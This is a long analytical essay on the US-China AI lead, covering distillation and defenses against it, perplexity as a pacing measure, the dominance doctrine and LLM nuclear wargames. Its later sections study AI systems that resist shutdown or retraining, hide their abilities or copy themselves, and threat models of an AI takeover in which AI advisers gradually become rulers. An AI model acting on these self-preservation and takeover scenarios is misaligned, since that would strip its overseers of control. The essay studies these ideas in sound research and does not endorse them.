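| Epoch AI | Publicly released models, on average | 7 months |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models, whatever their country | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Best Chinese open-weight model and the best closed models | 2–3 months |
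| The Cipher Brief | No method given | 2–3 months |

### What public scores leave out

Estimates based on scores cover only models that companies have released. On 4 December, Anthropic published a chart that includes three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above the company's best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). American labs often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese labs seem to rush theirs out, so ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch AI's seven-month estimate, though this correction is one author's guess. An American planner can ask American labs what they are holding back, but has to infer what Chinese labs have.

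Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, can also hide differences between models that score near the maximum. If one model answers 96 percent of the questions correctly and another answers 93 percent, they look almost equal, although the second makes 75 percent more mistakes. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe every benchmark as a product of its era and warn against using a single one to compare models from different years.

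Gaps expressed as percentages can mislead too. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 puts the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one, using ratings based on people's votes between pairs of answers. The top models are rated about 1,500, so the gap is about 40 points. Under the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. That is a modest advantage on ordinary questions, many of which both models can answer well, and it is weak evidence of how the models compare at research or hacking.

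A rival can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. A seven-month lag now therefore covers about as much progress as a 13-month lag did before that date.

Which country is ahead also depends on whether one measures ability, popularity or income. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that directs developers' requests to different models, eight of the ten most used models in August were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of them. Yet Tom's Hardware also reports that companies with closed models earned 96 percent of the revenue there in mid-2025. Open models also score lower when they must run on modest hardware. The best one that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top model, and the best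 that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below.

### How much of the gap China closes by copying

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic reported in February that Chinese companies had made 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose, about 13 million of them by MiniMax. A later campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million. IFP estimates that China's shortage of computing power would delay it by 13 months without distillation, and that distillation reduces the delay by about 6.5 months, although the evidence is scarce.

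According to a ChinaTalk essay, China probably gains more than this in total, because a follower can also use research ideas the leader has already tested, buy training data after its price has fallen, and steal secrets. The essay compares this to drafting in cycling, where a rider behind the leader faces less wind.

A simple model shows why a follower that copies may stay a steady distance behind. Suppose the leader makes one month of progress every month. The follower's own research produces 0.65 months of progress in that time, and copying closes 5 percent of the remaining gap:

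Change in the gap each month = 1 − 0.65 − 0.05 × gap

The gap settles at 0.35 ÷ 0.05 = 7 months. If better defenses cut the rate of copying in half, it settles at 14 months. The follower never overtakes the leader in this model, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. To take the lead, it would need faster research of its own. The numbers are illustrative, but by the same reasoning, a narrowing gap is poor evidence that a follower is about to take the lead.

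Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54 percent to less than 1 percent. If these defenses keep working, Chinese models should fall further behind.

But there are ways around these defenses. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. The defenses are weakest for programming, because a customer's own computer carries out many of the model's actions and can record them. Chinese labs also seem to have copied most in programming, which is the skill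 that matters most for automating AI research.

### Who gains from which estimate

Many people who talk about the gap benefit if others believe it is large or small. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American companies have used fear of China to ask for government contracts, lighter regulation and faster construction of data centers. In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started a huge AI project and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an influential warning about China in 2024 and soon afterward started a hedge fund that invests in chips and energy and is now worth more than $1.5 billion.

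Companies that agree about the danger can still want opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls those controls misguided. Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported two research groups that helped shape American policy toward China.

Other people benefit if the lead is large. A president can take credit for it, and those who want stricter AI rules can argue that the United States has time for them, as ChinaTalk and Astral Codex Ten both do in some form. Mozilla supports open models, and its chief technology officer called its report partly advocacy.

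None of this makes an estimate wrong, but estimates whose methods others can repeat deserve more weight. For publicly released models, these range from about three to eight months. Raschka's is the most recent but rests on a single Chinese model, while Epoch AI's is an average over a longer period. Unreleased models probably add a few months to the American lead.

The evidence may have little effect on how secure Americans feel. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, yet people kept describing China as catching up or even winning. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Underestimating one's own lead is the opposite of the overconfidence that psychologists usually find, and it could lead a government to give up a lot for a margin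 it already has.

### Measuring progress by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies track their progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests using it to set common limits on development. Perplexity comes from pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers usually report its logarithm:

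Log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token that actually appeared, p₂ is the probability it gave to the second, and so on. A lower log-perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 percent would have a log-perplexity of 0.69.

Pachocki tested OpenAI's models on the company's own code. GPT-3.5, the basis for the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, they correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent. Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

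He also concedes that companies measure perplexity on different text, that it does not correspond to any task people care about, that it misses improvements made after pretraining, and that nobody knows how low it can go.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published his company's own figures but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. His main objection concerns reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks successfully. It can make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

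| Model | Log-perplexity | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years separate them.

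Kaplan adds that companies could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining might push them toward more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to misbehave. He would rather combine several measures, including tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research.

Perplexity could still help in judging unreleased models, because a company can publish a figure without releasing the model, as OpenAI did for an internal model from November. But the published curves do not show whether OpenAI or Anthropic is ahead. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. To compare American and Chinese models this way, labs in both countries would have to test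 them on the same text, which none of the models had seen in training. A lab that wanted to hide its position would have reason to refuse.

### From a lead to a decisive advantage

The most ambitious claim about the value of an AI lead is that it could give one actor a decisive strategic advantage over all its rivals combined. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this the dominance doctrine in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. The argument for it has four premises: AI speeds up AI research, this widens a lead of months, the wider lead brings military superiority, and rivals cannot copy the leader or interfere in time.

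The conclusion depends on all four premises being true. Someone who thought each premise 70 percent likely, given the ones before it, should put only a 24 percent chance on all of them being true. Nobody has reliable figures for these probabilities, but a conclusion can be unlikely even when each premise it depends on is plausible.

### Does AI speed up AI research?

Good evidence now supports the first premise. Claude has led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work since August 2026 and takes part in more than 90 percent of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). The evaluation group METR, which had access to internal information, estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thought AI's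 contribution probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only if one includes unreleased models.

Outsiders cannot fully check this result. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. OpenAI explains its own acceleration differently, attributing most of its 2026 progress in pretraining to long-term research and spending on computing power, and a smaller part to automation.

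How much AI can accelerate research is also uncertain. Suppose half of the time in a research project goes to running experiments, which AI does not speed up. If AI does everything else ten times as fast, the project takes 55 percent as long, so research is only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did everything else instantly, research would be only twice as fast. AI could get around this limit by finding ideas that need fewer experiments. Pachocki expects something like this could happen in pretraining as early as 2027, because researchers in the field have sometimes missed simple insights for years.

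### Would a lead of months grow?

A lead can become much more valuable without getting longer if progress speeds up. If China stayed seven months behind while progress became ten times as fast, its models would lag by almost six years of progress at today's speed. Aschenbrenner argues that a few months could separate AI at roughly human level from AI far beyond it. But China would still reach each level seven months after the United States, so the Americans would have only seven months to use each advantage unless they could also slow China down.

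Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a leader would get far enough ahead to dominate. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches skilled humans on most cognitive tasks. They think domination may require a lead of many levels of capability, not one or two. They cite other researchers' argument that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. Better algorithms could be an exception, since each generation of AI might find ways to train the next one more efficiently.

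In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Sytsma (2026) examines when an economic lead from AGI would last. Sytsma models two competing economies and the gaps between them in technology, AI adoption, hardware and sometimes capital. Copying and competition shrink these gaps, but a gap in one area can also widen the others. Better technology leads to wider adoption, which produces data and experience that improve the technology, and the profits pay for more hardware.

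A simplified version with two gaps shows what decides the result:

Change in technology gap = b × use gap − a × technology gap

Change in use gap = c × technology gap − d × use gap

Here a and d are the rates at which each gap would shrink by itself, while b and c measure how strongly each gap widens the other. The lead grows if b × c is greater than a × d. Suppose both gaps would shrink by 30 percent a year by themselves. The lead then shrinks by about 10 percent a year if b and c are both 0.2, but eventually grows by about 10 percent a year if they are both 0.4.

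This condition doesn't include the size of the initial lead. A three-month lead could grow and an eighteen-month lead could disappear, depending on how strong the feedback is. A planner should therefore try to learn whether wider use of AI is improving the leader's models, and whether AI profits are paying for more computing power than rivals can afford.

Of thousands of simulations with different assumptions, some produced lasting dominance and others convergence. Wide use and reinvested profits were sometimes enough for dominance, even without AI that improves itself. Followers did much better if they responded while the gap was small. A late response could still work against a lead built on use and investment, but rarely against one built on self-improving AI. The model assumes that AGI can fully replace human workers and that companies can use it reliably, and it leaves out accidents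 and loss of control. It is therefore better for identifying what to watch than for estimating how likely dominance is.

### Would better AI bring military superiority?

Supporters of the third premise have in mind superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a country that alone possessed it might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs." Aschenbrenner expects the advantage to be decisive even against nuclear weapons. Amadori and colleagues list the mechanisms that supporters propose, including cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate, huge drone swarms, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

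Nuclear weapons are the hardest test for this premise, because a few surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack. Suppose a rival has 200 warheads that could reach the leader, and an attack has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. On average two would survive, and if each warhead's survival is independent of the others, the attack has only a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. Raising that to 90 percent would require about a 99.95 percent chance of destroying each warhead.

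The result changes if the failures are linked, as with the errors in estimates of rivals' strength. A cyberattack on the rival's command system might stop every missile at once, or AI might find a way to track all of its submarines. But the leader could never fully test such an attack beforehand, and the rival could respond by building more warheads or preparing to launch them sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the mere impression that AI can find hidden weapons might undermine nuclear stability.

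In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power in more hands. Fearon also contributed to the collection.

Below the nuclear level, a country has to turn a better AI model into working weapons and trained units. Military strength depends largely on having many of the most important weapons, and factories take time to build them. Slow procurement can also cancel a lead in AI. The Cipher Brief reports that the US military can take more than a year to certify a supplier and its model. If American forces needed twelve months to put a new model into service and Chinese forces needed four, Chinese forces would have an equally good model in service one month earlier, even if the United States had developed its model seven months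 before China.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A country would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes it might fail. CNAS identifies five ways in which AGI could shift power between the United States and China:

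- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects that follow from the other changes

Only the third is directly military. The fourth could badly weaken the country that built the AGI, and the political effects could help or hurt it. A government that judges the value of being first only by the gains in growth and weapons will therefore overestimate it.

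Kahl argues that AI involves several contests, including building the best models, controlling computing power, setting the standards that other countries use, and putting AI into robots, factories and military equipment. The United States leads in the first two. China could lead in spreading cheaper models abroad and in physical uses, and it already installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots. Kahl expects an uneven form of bipolarity, in which each country leads in different areas.

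Someone who accepts the first two premises could reply that a large enough lead in models would eventually decide the other contests too. Superintelligent AI could design better robots and factories, although people or machines would still have to build them. The disagreement is largely about how quickly AI research would accelerate. Kahl's separate contests may matter little if it accelerates enormously within months, but if the acceleration takes years, China has time to turn its industrial strength into power of its own.

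### Could rivals copy or interfere in time?

If a lead became decisive within a few months, rivals would have little time to react. The leader could also use AI to find weaknesses in its own computer security, and could stop selling access to its best models, which would make it harder for rivals to copy them through distillation.

At present, though, AI companies probably cannot prevent a determined government from stealing their models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally stand at the second or third of the five levels experts use to rate computer security. Only the fifth would protect a company against a top-priority operation by a powerful state, and a company could not reach it with a few months of quick fixes. CNAS evidently thinks copying would be possible, since it advises the US government to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China develops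 it first.

Stealing the leader's model would close only part of the gap. A country with one-sixteenth of the leader's computing power could run only about one-sixteenth as many copies. If both countries used their copies for AI research, the leader would soon pull ahead again. An advantage in computing power is therefore harder to copy than an advantage in models. Rivals could also sabotage the leader's data centers or jointly withhold the equipment it needs to make chips.

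The leading country may not be able to use everything its companies have. In the United States, private firms build the best models, and they do not always agree with the government about how those models should be used. Segal describes a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons in which the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, even though the armed forces were using Claude in operations against Iran. An American planner who assumes the government can use every American model is overestimating the government's position.

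The argument also depends on the unstated premise that the leader stays in control of its own AI. Amadori and colleagues point out that those who believe in dominance and those who fear human extinction largely agree about how fast AI will progress, and disagree mainly about whether this control would last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think very rapid progress would make loss of control more likely, because developers would have less time to test each system before building the next. A country could then outpace every foreign rival and still lose its power to its own AI.

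## AI systems as advisers and as rivals

Defense ministries and intelligence agencies are exploring the use of AI in analysis and crisis planning, so a government may soon ask an AI system whether its country is the strongest power. If AI systems become powerful and have goals of their own, humanity will have to ask whether it is stronger than those systems.

### How language models read a nuclear rival

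In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One country had better technology and many more warheads, and the other had the larger army. The three models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

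On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then chose what to actually do. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing badly. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear moves and threats.

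The game's rules probably explain much of this. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. The games are therefore weak evidence that these models would recommend nuclear strikes to a real government. Payne also cites a comparison by Lamparth and colleagues that is harder to dismiss. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

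The models' predictions are more useful to a planner, because the rules did not reward wrong ones. On a scale that ran up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, Claude's predictions in games without a deadline were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. But when a model underestimated its opponent, the average error was 135 to 179 points, depending on the model.

The worst misreadings came when a restrained opponent changed its behavior. GPT-5.2 usually held back in games without a deadline, and lost all four that it played against the other models. It won six of its eight games with a deadline. In one of these, Claude was far ahead with two turns left and wrote that GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat suggested its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. Gemini once noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be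 hiding a real attack, but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back, and lost.

The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of other details in the story. Still, a rival that has given way for years may resist once it thinks it has no more time, and a model trained on its past behavior could make the familiar mistake of missing the change, just as a human analyst could.

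Payne also describes a "superiority paradox." GPT-5.2 had the stronger nuclear arsenal in its games without a deadline, but lost them all because its opponents did not expect it to use those weapons. This fits the idea that power is usable only if its owner is willing to use it. But the rules rewarded willingness directly, so the games cannot show how much willingness matters compared with strength.

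### What such an adviser can tell a government

Language models also misjudge their own abilities. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at various tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, although Claude models did improve. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along. After experiencing failure, some but not all models became less overconfident and made much better decisions as a result.

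The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success. Suppose success at a task gains 100 and failure loses 150. The task is then worth attempting only if the chance of success is above 60 percent. A model that estimates its chance at 75 percent when it is really 50 percent will go ahead, and lose 25 on average. A government that checked only the model's reasoning, and not its estimate, would miss the error.

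A model that misjudges its own abilities might still judge a foreign navy well, so this is only indirect evidence about its value as an adviser. Payne's games are also indirect evidence, because the models received assessments of their opponent's forces and mainly had to judge intentions, and because they never faced more than one rival. Neither study tested whether a model can accurately rank a country among several powers.

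A government can still work out how far an adviser's answer should change its estimate if it knows how often the adviser is wrong. In the numerical example, the dominant actor puts its chance of being first at 68 percent. Suppose its AI adviser says "you are first" 90 percent of the time when that is true, but also 60 percent of the time when it is false, because it tends to agree with its client. Disagreement from such an adviser is more informative than agreement. A yes raises the estimate only from 68 to 76 percent, while a no lowers it to 35 percent.

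To measure those error rates, the government would need old cases with known answers that the adviser had not seen in training. It could also give the adviser the same evidence twice, asking it to estimate the chance of winning a war once as the government's adviser and once as the rival's. If the two estimates add up to well over 100 percent, the adviser is favoring whoever asks. Given the results with deadlines, the government could also repeat the question with and without time pressure.

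### Bargaining when AI is the rival

Humanity is the dominant actor on Earth today. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein asks what could happen if AI systems became strong enough to challenge it. He considers AI systems that can reason strategically, have goals that conflict with human goals, and have roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little risk, and much stronger ones would no more need to bargain with people than people need to bargain with ants.

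Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining argument to a war between humans and AIs that would destroy 20 percent of everything at stake. The two sides could not find a settlement if their estimates of their own chances of winning added up to more than 125 percent. He thinks many people will assume that AIs will always be obedient tools, and so will treat human victory as certain. In that case, no deal would satisfy both sides if the AIs gave themselves more than a 25 percent chance of winning.

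AI strength is also unusually hard to measure. Nobody knows how to use an AI system's test scores to estimate its chance of winning a war. The weapons would be largely digital, there has been no earlier war of this kind to use as a guide, and AI systems can behave unexpectedly in new situations. Goldstein accepts that this uncertainty would not cause war by itself, because both sides might be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. But humans and AIs may analyze the same evidence very differently, and bluffing is easier when nobody can check how strong the other side is.

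The second danger is that the balance of power could change quickly. AI systems improve as companies add data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may speed up their own development. This gives humans a reason to act early. Under the earlier condition for preventive war, with a war cost of 0.1 and the same weight on the future, humans with a 90 percent chance of winning now would prefer to fight if they expected that chance to fall below about 78 percent in ten years.

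A compromise may be impossible if the dispute is about power itself. If humans allow an AI to improve itself a little, it will be in a stronger position for the next negotiation, and if it accepts an off switch, it will be in a weaker one. Neither side can easily promise not to use the advantage it gains.

Goldstein adds that such a war might be hard to limit. Human enemies have sometimes spared each other's cities or civilians because each side had its own to protect. AIs may have no civilians or territory, and their data centers may be in human cities. With his illustrative figures, a side should limit its attacks only if it thinks the other side is more likely than not to do the same.

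The argument's least certain assumption is that AIs would act together. Goldstein describes how they might begin with strikes, then pool money and police one another, and eventually form something like a government. He also notes that uncoordinated AIs could still fight a guerrilla war. But AI systems from rival companies might have different goals, and some might side with humans. Humanity would then be the strongest of several actors and would mainly worry about which of the others might join forces.

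His remedies include better measurement of AI abilities, limits on how fast those abilities grow, and a separate territory for AIs, perhaps in Antarctica. Some of these conflict. A territory with its own government might make borders clearer, but it would also help AIs organize, though he suggests elsewhere making it harder for them to do so.

### Would legal rights lower the stakes?

Humans and AIs could face a security dilemma even if neither wanted a war. People might monitor, retrain or shut down an AI for safety, but an AI with goals of its own would see those measures as a threat to its goals. If it responded by hiding its abilities or copying itself to another computer, people would have more reason to shut it down.

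Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law makes this worse. AI systems are property, so their owners may delete or change them at will, and the state would help the owners if a system resisted. An owner whose AI shared 40 percent of the owner's goals would want to replace it with one that shared 80 percent. Since the first AI would already expect to be shut down, it would have little to lose by resisting, and threats of further punishment would do little to deter it.

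The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. In an ordinary security dilemma, by contrast, each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade could bring humans and AIs to peace. The table gives illustrative payoffs for each side.

| | Both hold back | This side attacks alone | The other attacks alone | Both attack |
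|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| With trade | 6 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Without trade, attacking is always better, whether the other side holds back (4 rather than 3) or attacks (1 rather than 0). Trade raises the value of peace to 6, so a side that expects peace should keep it, but a side that expects an attack should still attack first. With these numbers, holding back is better if the chance that the other side will also hold back is more than one in three.

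To make trade possible, Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. An AI might provide a new medicine in return for computing power for its own purposes. They think a right not to be shut down would do less good, because it would just transfer value from humans to AIs, and AIs could not trust humans to respect it for long. Many small trades would let each side build a record of keeping its word.

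The proposal depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI could gain from hiring people even if it were better than them at everything. Suppose an AI's computing power earns $1,000 an hour in research, and maintaining a data center would use one hour of that computing power. If a person needs ten hours to do the same work, the AI gains by paying them less than $100 an hour.

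That reply is weaker than it looks because companies can copy AI systems. If another copy could do the maintenance for $5, no one would pay a person $1,000 for it. Human labor keeps its value only while computing power is scarce or people can do something that copies cannot. Salib and Goldstein accept that the gains from trade could run out, for instance if AIs wanted the energy that people need to live.

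Rights could also make AIs more dangerous, since an AI that earns money can buy computing power, influence or weapons. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on AIs not using their wealth to become better able to harm people. They also argue that an AI able to win a war might still prefer trade, because war would bring losses and destroy its trading partners. They concede that this would not restrain an arbitrarily powerful AI, which could win with almost no losses and would need nothing from humans.

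The case for bargaining with AIs by granting them rights is strongest when they are powerful enough to do serious damage but not to win a conflict without heavy losses. Humans would have to grant the rights while they could still refuse, and an AI that later became much stronger could keep its wealth and ignore the conditions. Anyone who expects AI to pass quickly through that middle range of power has much less reason to accept the bargain.

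### Cortés, Pizarro and the danger from small newcomers

A dominant power can also lose to a newcomer that looks too small to matter. In *Cortes Pizarro and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo compares a possible AI takeover to three conquests by small European forces in the early sixteenth century.

| Commander | European soldiers | Target | Local allies | Epidemic |
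|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés, 1519–21 | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the final assault | Aztec Empire | 80,000–200,000 at the final assault | Smallpox from 1520 |
| Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 at first | Inca Empire | Some Inca generals and their forces | Already spreading when he arrived |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 | Ports around the Indian Ocean | Local forces | No part in his success |

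The Aztecs and the Incas both let the Spanish get close to their rulers. The Aztec emperor received Cortés in his capital, where Cortés took him hostage. The Inca emperor agreed to meet Pizarro, who ambushed his attendants and captured him. The Incas apparently did not expect such a small force to attack.

Kokotajlo thinks the Europeans had better weapons, though not overwhelmingly better, and more experience of this kind of conquest. An AI might likewise take over without miraculous technology if it were somewhat better than its opponents at strategy, persuasion and software. He argues against the view that an AI would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined.

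Local allies are the biggest problem for the comparison. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, the Spanish made up about 1 percent of the attacking force. Most of the army came from places such as Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. The Aztecs lost to a very large coalition that a small group of newcomers had helped bring together, which is much less surprising than losing to 500 men. The allies had also misjudged the Spanish, who later broke their agreements with them.

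Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might look like a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers that gradually become its real rulers. A government that compared its strength only with the AI's would miss this danger, as the Aztecs would have if they had counted only the Spaniards and not their local allies.

Disease is the other main objection. Smallpox killed many people in Mexico between the Spanish retreat from the capital in 1520 and the final siege. An epidemic had probably also killed the Inca emperor whose sons were fighting a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox struck Cortés's allies too, that the Aztecs still had a huge army at the end, and that disease did not help Afonso. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said further reading had not changed his overall opinion.

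Afonso's case does not fully answer the objection, because he set out to control ports rather than whole empires, and he had excellent ships. Both conquests of empires happened amid epidemics and deep political divisions. They show that a small force can defeat an opponent already in crisis, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would fare against a healthy, united one.

Kokotajlo also thinks few such attempts failed, but some notable ones did. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four are known to have survived. A Chinese fleet drove off the Portuguese in 1521. The three conquests show that a small newcomer can sometimes win, but they don't show how often this happens.

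### Should a supreme AI assume it has no superior?

Even an AI stronger than every person and every other AI on Earth would not know that it was the strongest being anywhere. Nick Bostrom (2024) argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that it probably would not be the strongest. He uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever beings have the most influence over reality as a whole. They might be advanced civilizations elsewhere in a vast or infinite universe, the creators of a simulation in which we live, or a god.

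Bostrom explains why the wishes of these beings should matter on Earth even though most of them could not reach it. Those who run a simulation could intervene directly. Distant beings might have influence without contact if they predict how others behave and treat them accordingly in the places they control. An AI that cares about what happens in those places would then have a reason to behave as those beings wish. Bostrom suggests that such beings may share norms, much as countries do, and that humans should build superintelligence to respect those norms.

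Applied to weaker agents, the argument is that an AI should treat humans as it would want a stronger being to treat it. A purely self-interested AI should cooperate with them if:

Chance of a superior that responds in kind × loss if it does > gain from exploiting the weak

If an AI would gain 4 by exploiting humans but lose 100 if a superior responded, cooperation is the better choice when the chance of such a response is above 4 percent. An AI might put a 20 percent chance on having a superior but think that only one in ten would know what it did and respond in this way. The combined chance is 2 percent, so exploiting humans would be the better choice. The dominant actor in the numerical example has a much more ordinary reason for restraint, which is a 32 percent chance that a rival is stronger. If any stronger rival would respond in kind, cooperation is the better choice once the possible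 loss is about three times the gain.

A sufficiently confident AI can reject this reasoning. If it were 99.9 percent sure that no superior would respond, the loss from a response would have to be about a thousand times the gain to deter it. Bostrom concedes that some of the self-interested reasons depend on particular kinds of uncertainty, which a better-informed civilization may no longer have. These reasons resemble the ones people have for choosing fair rules before they know their place in society, and an agent that has learned it is at the top may lose interest in fairness.

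The AI would find it hard to justify confidence that it is the strongest power, since it could defeat every rival on Earth and still not know whether it was in a simulation. But it also would not know what a stronger power would want. Bostrom's list of possible norms includes one that gives more powerful civilizations more votes. A stronger power might be indifferent to humans, or might even approve of exploiting them, and the AI would have to count that possibility against cooperating. It also could not make up for a tiny probability of punishment by imagining an enormous punishment, because it could imagine an equally large reward for the opposite behavior.

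Bostrom also gives moral reasons for humility. A traveler who shares a sleeping compartment with people who want the window open should respect their wishes even if he is strong enough to overrule them. Such reasons still apply when an AI becomes certain of its strength, but Bostrom notes that they may have no effect on an AI without moral motivations.

In *Humble Superintelligence* (January 2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes a case for restraint that applies even to an AI with no superior. He proposes designing superintelligent AI to take seriously the possibility that it is wrong, to make small changes and watch the results, and to seek the agreement of others before acting. A professor who knows far more about Kant than any student can still accept that a student may be right about a particular passage. An AI could keep the same attitude by imagining another superintelligence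 that disagreed with it.

Schwitzgebel's argument for seeking agreement applies even to agents with excellent judgment. If any agent can carry out a drastic plan alone, one mistaken agent is enough for it to happen. Suppose 100 agents consider a harmful plan, and each has a 1 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is good. If their errors are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will act. He adds that two superintelligences may be unable to predict each other, because predicting the other's decision may require carrying out all of its reasoning.

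Schwitzgebel also suggests a version inspired by Daoism, in which an AI would value humans as a nature lover values wild animals, and leave them alone. A commenter, Jared Harris, objected that such an AI might preserve what it found beautiful about people against their wishes, and Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. It is safer for an AI to ask people what they want than to rely on its own appreciation of them.

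Schwitzgebel thinks designers could probably make an AI humble, but does not explain how. The overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found suggests that greater ability will not automatically bring humility. Competition also discourages humility, because an AI that pauses to consult others may lose to one that does not. A humble AI would be safest if it had a comfortable lead, or if its rivals were humble too.

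## Choosing a plan when rank is uncertain

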